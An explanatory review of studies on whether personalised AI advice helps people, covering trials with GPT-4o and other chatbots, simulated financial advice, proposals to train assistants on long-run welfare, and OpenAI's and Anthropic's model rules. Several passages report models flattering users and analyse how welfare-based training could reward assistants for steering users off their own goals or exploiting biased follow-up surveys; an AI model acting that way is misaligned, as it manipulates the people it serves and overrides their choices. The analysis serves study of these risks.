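The largest trial comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people to represent the UK population. Each participant chose to discuss health, careers or relationships, answered questions about their mood, well-being and circumstances, and then talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, about 95 percent of them reported how they were and whether they had followed the model's advice.

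The study randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups. In eight of them, GPT-4o gave advice on the chosen subject, and the groups covered every combination of three variations: whether its instructions emphasised safe practice, whether they asked for concrete steps, and whether it could read the participant's personal details and earlier answers. In the ninth, the control group, participants talked with the chatbot about their hobbies and interests.

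Of the people who received advice on a personal problem, 75.6 percent later said they had followed it. Giving GPT-4o personal data raised the figure from 73.6 to 77.7 percent, or about one extra person in 25. No other variation had a reliable effect, and the size of this one was uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 8 percentage points. GPT-4o made suggestions at about the same rate with and without personal data, so more frequent advice doesn't explain the increase. Its suggestions may have suited people better or only sounded more suitable.

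People whose adviser had personal data also reported higher well-being at the follow-up than people whose adviser had none. But those who received advice ended up no better off than those who had chatted about hobbies. Both findings can be true if the hobby group scored in between. If the nine groups were about equal in size, roughly 1,000 people had an adviser with personal data and 1,000 had one without, but only about 250 talked about hobbies. A small difference is easier to detect between the two large groups than between either of them and the hobby group.

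In August 2026, the team released a version of the paper with almost three times as many people and two more models. A Japanese news article, 山下 (2026), *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査*, gives the main figures.

| | First version | August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,302 | 6,474 |
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro |
| Said they followed advice on a personal problem | 75.6% | 74.6–79.3% |
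| Said they followed advice from a hobby chat | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Lasting gain in well-being over a hobby chat | None found | None found |

The larger trial again varied whether the model had personal data, but neither 山下 nor a second Japanese summary, ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), reports what difference this made, including whether the two advantages of personal data held. The first version's gap in advice-following was barely distinguishable from zero, so a larger sample could easily have changed it.

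The well-being result is firmer because it held with more people and with all three models. According to ぱふぅ家のホームページ, well-being rose immediately after both kinds of conversation and was back at its original level two to three weeks later. The immediate rise was smaller when people talked about a problem than when they talked about a hobby. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether a conversation is better than none, but the return to the original level gives little sign of lasting benefit from either kind.

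People who said they had followed the advice reported improved well-being. People who had followed a suggestion about a hobby also reported an improvement, so solving a personal problem is unlikely to have been the cause. Carrying out almost any plan may make people feel better, or people whose weeks are going well may be more likely to carry out their plans.

Reports of following advice may also overstate its effect. More than half of the hobby group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, although the researchers had not told it to give any, but some of these people may have done the same thing anyway. People's trust in an adviser is also poor evidence that it changed what they did. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided how much to donate after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice,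 and their decisions had real consequences. Participants found the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but average donations were no different across the three groups. These averages could hide advisers who led some people to give more and others to give less.

The UK trial also excluded some of the risk of ordinary use, because a filter replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. In the larger version, 73 participants would otherwise have received at least one such reply.

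### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

A single conversation gives an assistant little opportunity to use what it knows. At Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested a longer acquaintance. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The topics included setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. Everyone first completed a questionnaire about their personality, habits and life events, which typically took 26 minutes. The researchers then assigned people at random to three versions of the chatbot:

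- **No data:** the chatbot knew nothing about the user and forgot each conversation.
- **Survey data:** it had a summary of the user's questionnaire, in which a high score for "need for cognition", for example, became "likes mental challenges".
- **Memory:** it had a summary of the user's conversations on previous days.

People noticed the personalisation. On a combined measure of how well the chatbot seemed to know them and adapt to them, they rated the survey version 0.79 standard deviations above the version without data, and the memory version 0.67 above it, both large differences. But they didn't find the personalised replies more appropriate or the chatbot more competent. Ratings of its usefulness and of how close people felt to it rose over the five days in all three groups, and no faster in the groups with personalisation.

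Akbulut and colleagues designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller benefits. Its result still counts against the idea that people will obviously get better advice from a chatbot that knows them. An earlier trial by Hannah Rose Kirk and others, which they summarise, had a similar result. A chatbot with access to past conversations did no more for people's social and emotional health than one without, though people were more inclined to see it as a friend.

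Personal data seemed to put people off. After the first conversation, people in both personalised groups rated themselves less likely to take the chatbot's advice than people in the group without data did. The gap was 0.41 standard deviations for the survey group and 0.35 for the memory group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find a chatbot intrusive if it seems to know something about them the first time they talk to it.

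This can't explain the memory group's reluctance, because on the first day there were no earlier conversations to remember, so its chatbot had no stored data about anyone. According to a footnote in the paper, that chatbot did have the same instructions for personalising its replies as the survey group's chatbot. Those instructions may have changed how it talked even when it had nothing to personalise with, for instance by making it ask more questions before giving advice. They could also account for most of the survey group's reluctance, since the two groups differed from the third by similar amounts. Alternatively, chance may have put unusually receptive people in the third group, which would make the other two look reluctant. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a fourth group a chatbot with the same instructions and someone else's questionnaire answers.

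Whatever caused the reluctance, people in all groups became more willing to take advice over the five days, and the survey group caught up fastest.

Memory may also have increased the chatbot's influence in ways that people didn't report. The researchers counted how often people revealed something about themselves. This rose faster in the memory group, although that group didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. In a separate task at the end, people chose which of an AI system's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object to accept. The memory group accepted more of the plausible suggestions than the group without data, but no more of the impossible ones. These findings were exploratory and the effects were small. If they hold up, a chatbot with a memory collects more data about its users and influences them somewhat more, but they don't find its advice any more useful.

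The trial tested only part of what enthusiasts for choice engines have in mind. The chatbot was allowed to use what people had stated but instructed not to speculate further about them. An assistant that inferred from someone's calendar that they were overcommitted might give better advice than one told that they "often stay on task", but it might also misjudge them more often.

### When the adviser gets the client wrong

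It is hard to say what good relationship advice would have been, but Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) found a way to grade investment advice. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, they assigned participants preferences instead of trying to discover them. Each of the 64 participants read a description of an invented investor and then talked to an AI adviser as if they were that person.

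One investor was Jason Matthews, a cautious planner of 30 who wants steady returns and regular dividends. His description didn't list his preferences outright, so the adviser had to ask about them and the participant had to infer the answers. The participant then discussed several companies with the adviser, one at a time, and rated each as an investment. A financial expert had already scored the companies by how many of Jason's three preferences they met. Coca-Cola met all three and Amazon met none, so a participant who rated Amazon highly had been badly advised.

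The AI advisers often matched human ones at finding out what the investor wanted, but had trouble when the investor's wishes conflicted. Personalised advice improved people's choices when the adviser had understood them, but when it had misunderstood them, the advice had little effect or steered them towards unsuitable companies. For example, an adviser that wrongly concludes that Jason likes risk will present Amazon's risks as reasons to buy, when they ought to put him off.

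People didn't notice when the advice was poor. Takayanagi and colleagues also compared two personalised advisers with different personalities. Participants trusted the extroverted one more and were more satisfied with it, although it gave worse advice, so a company that chose between the two by asking its customers would have picked the worse adviser.

Participants may have been less alert than they would be with their own savings, and the sample was small. Models have also improved greatly since early 2025, so they probably misunderstand users less often now. But people may not have become better at noticing the misunderstandings that remain, especially if the explanations also become more fluent.

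### A lifetime of following financial advice

Nobody has yet followed an AI adviser from their first job to retirement, but *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) simulates what would happen if people did. The researchers asked 1,000 American adults to write the message they would send to an AI system for help with spending and investing. They then simulated people who start work at 22, retire at 65 and live to 89 at most, with realistic wages, job losses, taxes and investment returns. For each year of a simulated life, they took a message from a real person in similar circumstances, inserted the simulated person's finances and sent it to GPT-5.2. The simulated person followed the advice, and the results became the starting point for the next year.

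The advice was mostly sensible. Following it left nearly all the simulated people over 30 with substantial savings to fall back on, which many of the real respondents lacked. More than 99 percent of the simulated people invested in stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and the proportion of their money in stocks fell with age after 45. Only a few percent went into individual companies, gold or cryptocurrency. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results, and MIT Sloan's summary of the research also lists GPT-5.6 among the models tested.

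The advice was weaker on finer points. The simulated people cut their spending too sharply when they lost a job, even with money in the bank, and spent too little of their savings in retirement. Spending became smoother when the researchers replaced the ordinary messages with a carefully written one that gave all the relevant facts, so part of the problem was that people had left some of those facts out.

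The standard for "better" here is life-cycle theory, the economists' account of how people should spread their spending over their lives. In its usual form, the satisfaction from spending an amount c in a year is

u(c) = c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

where a higher γ means that a person dislikes risk and uneven spending more. If γ is 2, this simplifies to −1/c. Suppose somebody has $80,000 to spend over two years and earns no interest. In thousands, spending 60 and then 20 gives −1/60 − 1/20, or about −0.067. An even split gives −1/40 − 1/40, which is −0.05 and therefore better.

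But this assumes that both years count equally. A person who gives the second year half as much weight does best by spending about $47,000 and then $33,000, rather than splitting the money evenly. The benchmark has to assume how patient people are and how much they dislike risk, and advice can move people closer to it whether or not they share those attitudes. Some savings are useful to almost anyone, but how much to enjoy at 30 and how much to keep for 80 depends more on the person.

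Choukhmane and colleagues also found that simulated people whose messages came from men retired with around 5 percent more wealth than those whose messages came from women, partly because GPT-5.2 recommended that women hold fewer shares. The researchers then added a label such as "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to messages that hadn't mentioned gender. About a third of the difference in recommended shares came from the model answering the same message differently depending on the label, and the rest came from men and women writing different messages. Women may prefer less risk on average, in which case the model was using a fact about the group to guess at an individual's preferences. A woman who is comfortable with risk would get worse advice for having mentioned her gender.

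Everyone in the simulation followed the advice, so the results show what the advice would lead to, but not how many people would follow it.

### Living with assistants and without them

Surveys of existing users cover longer periods, but make causes harder to identify. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) covers users of Claude, the company's own assistant. According to a Chinese summary, 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again six months later. It asked about life satisfaction, how capable people felt, how they saw themselves and their relationships with others.

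How much people used Claude had no clear connection with their well-being, but people who used AI deliberately, meaning they felt that they chose when to use it and could control their use, scored better on all four measures. The strongest correlation was 0.36, between deliberate use and how people saw themselves, which corresponds to about 13 percent of the variation in that measure (0.36²). The connection could run either way, since people who feel in charge of their lives probably also feel in charge of the software they use.

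Among people who answered both surveys, only the sense of being capable changed significantly, falling from 4.21 to 4.12. It fell by 0.27 among those aged 18 to 24, three times the average fall. A quarter of that age group reported losing skills, compared with 7 percent of people aged 45 or over. Yet in interviews about skills, 80 percent of participants said they had improved a skill or learned a new one. The surveys had no comparison group of people who didn't use AI, and most of the original participants didn't take the second one, so the fall may have little to do with Claude.

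An experiment can do better by taking assistants away from people who already use them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A lottery decided whether each person gave up AI assistants for one day or fourteen, and software on their computers blocked more than thirty assistants. The control group gave them up for one day, rather than none, so that both groups would feel they were in the same sort of study.

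After two weeks, the people who had stopped for longer were less lonely than the control group by 0.10 standard deviations. This is a small effect, which would make an average person less lonely than about 54% of people instead of 50%. They also saw more people in person, felt better supported, and worked about as much as the control group. But the researchers found no significant effect on their emotional state or broader psychological well-being.

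Participants were surveyed again two weeks after the study, when everyone could use AI again. The difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, and the people who had stopped using AI for fourteen days also felt more competent and more in control of their lives. These last two results need replicating, because only 442 people answered the survey and neither difference was present when the fourteen days ended. The researchers also recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out those who depended on it most.

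These people hadn't been using ChatGPT as a friend, and 84 percent of them used it most often to get things done. Some said that without it they had asked family, friends or colleagues instead. Someone who asks an assistant how to fix a tap gets a good answer and doesn't ring their father. They would probably rate the assistant highly, and its records wouldn't include the call they didn't make. An assistant that tried to learn this person's preferences from their requests and ratings couldn't detect this downside of its help.

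Zhao and colleagues tested assistants as a whole, with whatever memory and personalisation people already had. Their results therefore don't show that personalisation itself makes people lonelier, or that an assistant would have the same effect if it sometimes suggested that users ring their fathers.

### Whether the advice matched what people wanted

None of these studies measured whether an assistant steered people towards what they wanted on reflection. Takayanagi and colleagues came closest to checking advice against preferences, but the preferences belonged to invented investors. The UK trial measured well-being, which can rise or fall whether or not the advice matched what the person wanted.

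Average results can also hide large effects on individuals. Suppose a trial sends bedtime reminders to 78 people like Ada, who loses 1 by going to bed, and 22 like Ben, who gains 3.5. If they all go to bed, the losses total 78 and the gains 77, so the trial finds almost no average effect. An assistant that could tell the two groups apart would remind only the 22 people like Ben, producing the gain of 77 without the losses.

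If personal data let an assistant learn enough about users' true preferences to nudge them, people with a personalised adviser should end up better off than people with an ordinary one. The UK trial found this in its first version, which is mildly encouraging. But people might also feel better because the adviser seemed to take an interest in them. To tell the difference, researchers would have to know which participants had received advice that suited them.

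People can give some of this information themselves if researchers show them what they have been doing. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (*LLMs as Oracles*, 2026) studied people who treat AI systems as authorities on personal matters, such as whether a relationship is right for them. They analysed 140,000 messages donated by 52 people and showed each person how often they had done this. Many had been unaware of it and were dissatisfied when they found out. Fifty-two volunteers are too few to represent users in general, and people may express regret because a researcher has just shown them their habits. But the participants were judging their own use of AI, which ratings given after each answer would have missed. The study covered the habit of relying on AI, and nobody has done the same for individual pieces of advice.

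A trial could test whether people advised by personalised AI end up better off. Before anyone received advice, researchers would ask participants on several calm occasions what they wanted to do about sleep, money or seeing friends, and how much help they wanted. They would keep these answers from the assistant. Some participants would then get an assistant with their personal data, some an assistant without it, and some no assistant. The researchers would compare each nudge with what the person had said they wanted, then ask everyone the same questions again at the end.

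The group with no assistant would be essential, because using an assistant can change people's answers. In the DeepMind trial, people became more accepting of seeking advice, care and friendship from chatbots over the five days, including those whose chatbot knew nothing about them. Akbulut and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot, so they can't say how much of this change the conversations caused.

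Some participants would probably give different answers on different days, even when calm. The researchers couldn't score nudges for these people as right or wrong, but they would learn how common such people are and on which subjects their answers change.

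## Training assistants on users' long-run welfare

If researchers can measure whether an assistant's advice leaves people better off, developers could use the same measurements to train it. Developers now rely heavily on judgements that people make within minutes of reading an answer. Under several proposals from 2026, they would train assistants on later outcomes, such as whether a user regrets a decision or gets closer to a goal.

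### What quick judgements reward

Developers commonly tune an assistant by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which is better. They use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the standard version, an answer with score r_A beats one with score r_B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73 percent of the time. Developers then adjust the assistant until its own answers score well.

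Training on human ratings works when raters can judge an answer on the spot, for instance by running a piece of code, but less well when someone asks whether to leave their job. If most raters prefer the encouraging answer, it gets the higher score, and what happens to the person afterwards does not affect that score.

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call this problem alignment myopia, meaning that developers focus on what users prefer now and think too little about what follows. They compare AI's immediate benefits with its possible long-term harms in four areas.

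| Area | What users gain at once | What long use may cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Less effort and faster work | Weaker recall, judgement and expertise |
| Relationships | Advice, practice and company | Patience with other people, and time spent with them |
| Emotions | Comfort at any hour | Resilience, if they come to depend on the assistant |
| Identity and agency | Somewhere to try out ideas about themselves without being judged | Trust in their own intuition |

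One example is a year-long study of cancer specialists, who got more done with AI at first but gradually lost expertise. Ratings from the early months would have captured only the gain.

Evidence like this shows that long use can harm people, but not that short-term training causes the harm. Doctors' judgement might weaken when they use any tool that judges well, however its developers trained it. Denton and colleagues accept that training is only one cause among several. They also report lasting benefits, such as less chronic loneliness among people who use AI companions and already have some friends.

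Flattery is more clearly linked to training, because raters tend to reward it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite tests in which models endorsed users' questionable accounts of a situation far more often than people did. They also note that OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering.

Measuring over a longer period doesn't guarantee a better target. Designers of recommender systems first maximised clicks and later moved to "long-term value". But as Denton and colleagues explain, they mostly measured this by whether users kept coming back, which videos that leave people wanting more can also achieve. An AI company could make the same mistake by treating a renewed subscription as a sign that the user's life is going well.

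### A well-being mode and "positive alignment"

Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer at least one mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in, and the usual training would remain in place for work such as coding and summarising. In the new mode, users would also choose whether the assistant acts as a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks a problem through with them, or a "coach" that challenges them. When the assistant objected to something, it would briefly give a reason based on the evidence or the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues argue that we trust good mentors and therapists partly because they will tell us things we don't want to hear.

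In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose a broader programme. They compare today's AI safety research to psychology when it mainly studied mental illness. They argue that preventing harm is necessary, but that a model can obey every safety rule and still do little to help anyone live well. They want developers to consider human flourishing at every stage, from choosing training texts to testing the model, and insist that people and communities should decide for themselves what flourishing means.

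To implement either proposal through training, a developer would need a measure of welfare, a date for measuring it, a way to attribute the result to particular conversations, and a rule for cases where the user disagrees with the measure.

### Choosing what to measure

Anderson and colleagues suggest starting with established questionnaires. One is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, on which people rate their agreement with five statements about their lives, for a total score between 5 and 35. Another, the PERMA Profiler, covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Researchers could add outcomes specific to the decision, such as whether the user regrets it.

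Suppose Ruth is two years from the end of a hard engineering degree. She tells her assistant that she wants to finish, although she expects to be tired and lonely until she does. The assistant could help her keep going or talk her into an easier course. Suppose also that her life satisfaction would change as follows and then stay at its year 3 level.

| End of year | Score if she finishes | Score if she switches | Running total, finishing minus switching |
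|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 26 | −8 |
| 2 | 19 | 25 | −14 |
| 3 | 27 | 24 | −11 |
| 7 | 27 | 24 | +1 |

If developers reward the assistant for Ruth's score after one year, it will learn to recommend the easier course, which scores 8 points higher. Her well-being score will improve, but she won't get the degree she said she wanted. The assistant would not be correcting a mistake, because she foresaw the bad years and thought the degree was worth them.

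It is again unclear what "true preference" means. Laukkonen and colleagues sort philosophical theories of well-being into four families, which imply different conclusions about Ruth.

| Theory | What makes a life go well | What it favours for Ruth in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonic | Pleasure and satisfaction | Switching |
| Conative | Getting what one wants, including what one would want if informed | Finishing |
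| Objective list | Goods such as relationships, autonomy and accomplishment | Friends count for switching, accomplishment for finishing |
| Perfectionist | Exercising human capacities well, such as courage and self-mastery | Probably finishing |

Laukkonen and colleagues don't want to choose between the theories. They expect the different goods to support one another, since virtues help people achieve their goals, and achieving goals makes them happy. This is often true, and may be true of Ruth in the long run. But training needs a way to rank outcomes, such as a single score, so when the goods conflict, the assistant's behaviour will depend on how the developers have weighted them.

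The developers could give points for progress towards a user's goals, which Anderson and colleagues include among the outcomes that matter. If a year of progress on the degree earned more than 8 points, the assistant would learn to help Ruth finish. But it would also learn to keep Tom on the course, even though he enrolled to please his parents and would be right to leave, so no single weight suits both students. An assistant that could influence their goals might also score well by persuading them to choose easier ones.

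### Waiting for the result

Anderson and colleagues propose following up with willing users days or weeks after a conversation. That is long enough to judge some decisions. An assistant that helps the bedtime user get to bed earlier could find out within two weeks whether they feel better during the day and whether they miss their videos.

For Ruth, even a year is too short. If the developers add up her yearly scores, finishing doesn't have the higher total until year seven, when the model that advised her will be long obsolete. They could instead count only her score at the end of year three, which favours finishing but ignores two unhappy years. When the developers choose a date, they also choose how much weight to give the near future relative to the distant future. The bedtime user's choices couldn't settle how to weigh the two either.

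The questionnaire may also never detect Ruth's loss. Anderson and colleagues cite research showing that people get used to changes in their lives, so gains in well-being often fade. They use this to argue against pursuing short-term boosts, but losses in well-being can fade too. Ruth's satisfaction might return to its usual level whether or not she becomes an engineer, and the questionnaire would then show no harm from giving up the degree.

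If we ask Ruth about regret instead, the problem of changed preferences returns, because she may end up sincerely glad of whichever course the assistant steered her towards.

### Which conversation gets the credit?

Suppose the developers choose a welfare measure and a date to apply it. By then, Ruth has had 300 conversations with the assistant, but she also has a new flatmate and a bad lecturer. Her score is a single number, so the developers can't tell from it which of these made the difference. Engineers call this the credit-assignment problem. Denton and colleagues similarly say that in studies that follow people over time, it is hard to trace what happens to users back to particular things a model did, and that the evidence usually arrives after developers have finished the model.

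Anderson and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who keeps asking what someone's ambiguous romantic signals mean. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer on any one evening. Over several weeks, such answers can keep the user from facing the truth, but a rater who sees only one of them has no reason to mark it down. Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways for training to take these longer-term effects into account.

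The easiest method is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user live with uncertainty or see the other person's side. Developers can already do this, but someone first has to check that these features lead to better lives. Even if they do on average, they may not for a particular user, so the knowledge problem remains. For example, someone who has spent a month considering the other person's side may need to hear that the relationship is over.

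A more expensive method uses a value model, which predicts the final outcome from an unfinished conversation. The assistant then gets credit for each change in the prediction:

credit for a reply = predicted outcome after it − predicted outcome before it

For example, suppose the model first predicts a final score of 22 for Ruth, then 24 after one reply and 21 after the next. After a third reply, her actual score is 26. The credits are +2, −3 and +5, which add up to 4, the difference between her actual score and the first prediction. The total would be the same whatever the predictions in between, so the assistant gets more frequent feedback without a new goal. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that this method helps to distribute credit but doesn't determine what deserves it, so if the final score rewards the wrong thing, the credits will too.

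The predictions can also mislead. Students who ask about switching courses are often already exhausted, and exhausted students may report low satisfaction months later no matter what anyone tells them. A value model trained on their conversations could learn to predict a bad outcome whenever a reply mentions switching. It would then penalise an assistant for raising the subject with Tom, who needs to talk about it.

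The most resource-intensive method is to compare users' whole conversation histories and train the assistant to reply as it did in those that ended with less regret or greater clarity. This avoids having to work out how much each reply contributed to the outcome. But the histories usually belong to different people, who might have ended up differently even with the same advice.

Random assignment can deal with differences between people if the groups are large enough. To detect a difference of d standard deviations between two groups with conventional reliability, researchers need roughly

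16 / d²

people in each. A difference of 0.1 requires about 1,600 people per group. If one kind of reply changes the final score by only 0.01, the number rises to 160,000. The largest AI companies have enough users for such experiments, but the result would be an average. It could show that encouraging students to persist helps slightly more often than it hurts, without showing whether Ruth is one of those it helps. Nobody can observe her both finishing and switching.

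### Noise and privacy

Anderson and colleagues respond to the objection about noise by agreeing that follow-ups will be sparse and hard to interpret. But companies already use measures such as engagement, which also affect people's lives in the long run, and nobody checks these measures against how those lives turn out. Even a rough measure of users' long-run welfare may well be better than a precise measure of engagement.

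Collecting more responses reduces random error, but it doesn't correct bias in who responds. Suppose an assistant's advice raises the satisfaction of 60 users by 2 points each and lowers that of 40 others by 3, so the average change is zero. If everyone who gained answers the follow-up but only half of those who lost do, the average among the 80 who answer is a gain of 0.75. Training on these answers would reward advice that makes the people it harms less likely to reply. The risk is realistic, since fewer than three in ten participants in Anthropic's survey of Claude users answered again six months later.

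As Anderson and colleagues suggest, it is better to use follow-ups for testing first, and for training only once researchers have validated them. An evaluator who knows that a survey is biased can allow for the bias when reading the results. But training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, including behaviour that exploits the survey's flaws.

To protect privacy, they propose making follow-ups voluntary and collecting as little data as possible. That would be enough for a short survey about sleep, but it fits less well with the rest of their plan. To credit a conversation with an outcome months later, a company has to keep at least some record of the conversation and link it to the person's later answers. Working out what suits Ruth, rather than students in general, takes even more information. A company that collected very little could learn which styles of advice tend to help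 people, but it would lose much of the personal knowledge that was supposed to make AI better than a uniform nudge.

Volunteers may also differ from other users. People who switch on a coach and agree to answer surveys probably like being challenged, so advice that suits them may annoy other people.

### When the user disagrees with the score

If Ruth wants to finish her degree but the easier course scores higher, Anderson and colleagues would let her decide. Their answer to the charge of paternalism is that users choose the mode, are told why the assistant disagrees, and can overrule it or leave. Laukkonen and colleagues make the same distinction between "consented guidance", where people authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher-order goals, and "technocratic imposition", where somebody else sets the goals.

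Consent removes the most objectionable kind of paternalism. But few people would turn down something called a well-being mode, and Ruth couldn't tell from the name that it may steer her away from her degree. Anderson and colleagues concede that labels and defaults can steer users even when the mode is optional. They want auditors to check these labels and defaults, and companies to disclose what each mode optimises. If Ruth could read that this one maximises life satisfaction after a year, she would know to choose something else.

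The right to overrule the assistant offers less protection than it appears to, because it is a feature of the product and doesn't change what the model is rewarded for in training. In the first year, the model earns 8 more points if Ruth gives in than if she insists on finishing. Training will therefore favour replies that make her less likely to insist, even if the override button works perfectly. Anderson and colleagues propose explicit limits on manipulation during training, and the scheme needs them. But the developers would then need a way to tell a good argument for switching from an unfair one, and Ruth's later satisfaction can't provide it.

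Letting users switch modes has a drawback for the bedtime user. They might choose the coach at four in the afternoon, then switch to the concierge at eleven so that the assistant stops mentioning the time. Anderson and colleagues would allow this, so the choice made at eleven would prevail on any night when the user cared enough to switch. If users couldn't switch, the developers would have to decide that the afternoon's judgement counts for more.

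Denton and colleagues leave the conflict more open, asking developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values. They oppose replacing users' current preferences with one fixed idea of their welfare, partly because standards of well-being differ between people and cultures. Such disclosure would let outsiders see and criticise the choice a company made for Ruth, but it wouldn't tell the company how to choose.

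### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The two companies already give their models rules for cases where a user's request conflicts with what might be better for the user later. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The latest version, released on October 29, 2026, is based on faithfulness to human intent. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should serve what people value, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that.

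*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage that deals most directly with true preferences. In it, OpenAI warns that a model that takes instructions only literally, or seeks immediate approval, is least useful when the user has failed to foresee something. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. OpenAI therefore wants the model to consider how the user might respond to new information, overlooked consequences or time to think. If someone might regret sending an angry email, the model can say so, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

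Under this rule, a guess about a user's purified or reflective preferences can justify raising a point with the user, but not acting against what the user decides. OpenAI applies similar caution to what its models remember. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a preference that GPT infers from context must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank, and GPT should not treat a single request as a standing preference. Under the Model Spec, GPT should also strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

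In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its model, Claude, to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic or dishonest. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply provide it. This doesn't apply if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. When a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, Claude should generally lean towards respecting their choice.

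Suppose Ruth fails a test and, at 1 a.m., asks an assistant to write an email withdrawing from her degree. Both companies' rules lead to much the same response. The assistant can remind her that she wanted to finish and suggest waiting until morning. If she still wants the email, the assistant should write it.

The rules could diverge when Ruth asks for complete solutions to her problem sheets. Suppose she has never said she wants to solve them herself, but the assistant infers it from her plan to become an engineer. Under OpenAI's rule, GPT can mention the concern but can't let its inference override her request. Anthropic gives such an inference more weight, so Claude might first offer a hint or ask whether she wants to try the next one alone. The difference may be small in practice, since Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's choices about their own lives. But Anthropic's approach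 relies more on the model's ability to tell what a user would endorse, an ability that critics of nudging doubt.

Both sets of rules concern how an assistant should answer, so a developer can check a reply against them immediately, without waiting years for a well-being score or working out how much the assistant contributed to it. But a model could follow the rules perfectly and developers still wouldn't know whether its users' lives went better. The models also don't always follow the rules. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and in *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always match the document.

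Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. The angry email fits this description, because waiting until morning does little harm and nobody can unsend an email. Ruth would be harder to advise if she asked for the withdrawal email calmly, in daylight, for the third time, after twice thanking the assistant for talking her out of it. Her gratitude is a reason to remind her once more of what she said before. But if she has heard the case for waiting and still wants to leave, GPT should write the email under OpenAI's rule, even if it predicts that she would have thanked it again for talking her out of leaving.

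## Ways of helping that need less knowledge of the user

An assistant can remind Ruth that she wanted to finish her degree without knowing whether finishing would be good for her. If it made the withdrawal email hard to get, it would be assuming that she is better off staying. The table below uses the bedtime user to illustrate six ways of helping, ordered by how much the assistant must assume about the user's true preferences.

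| Way of helping | What the assistant might do at ten to eleven | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and explaining options | Mention that the film will still be available tomorrow | The user would want to know this |
| Asking | Ask whether the user wants to stop at eleven tonight | The user has an answer or can form one, and it is worth the interruption |
| Prompting reflection | Ask how the user felt after the last late night | The user will judge better after thinking about this |
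| A reminder the user set up | Say that it is ten to eleven, as requested | The request still stands |
| A disclosed default that is easy to refuse | Stop automatic play at eleven, with a notice and a button to carry on | Stopping suits most people in this position |
| Unrequested steering | Quietly suggest duller videos | This user truly prefers bed tonight |

Placing an option near the top can still strongly influence people. Judging by the book experiment, an assistant that gives a one-sided explanation of the options may steer its user more than one that sets a default.

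### Judging help by the options it gives

Sugden doubted that people have coherent preferences, so he looked for a standard that doesn't require them. *The opportunity criterion* (Sugden, 2004) proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people. An arrangement becomes better for someone if it adds options without removing any. By this standard, a counter with both cake and fruit is better for Joe, who takes whatever is in front, than a counter with only fruit, whichever he eats.

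This standard rests on a view of what a person is. Sugden's *Opportunity and Preference Learning* describes someone who regards the preferences they will act on in future as their own, even if they don't yet know what they will be or would like them to be different. Such a person wants their options kept open and doesn't need an adviser to work out which of their changing preferences are the true ones.

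Collins (2018), in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, quotes Sugden's answer to people who ask what he would do about obesity. If he saw a very overweight stranger order a huge breakfast in a roadside restaurant, he would do nothing, because it would be none of his business. He also refuses to imagine himself as a benevolent autocrat. An AI assistant's position is different because the user has asked for its help, but a request for help ordering a meal doesn't give it permission to try to change the user's diet.

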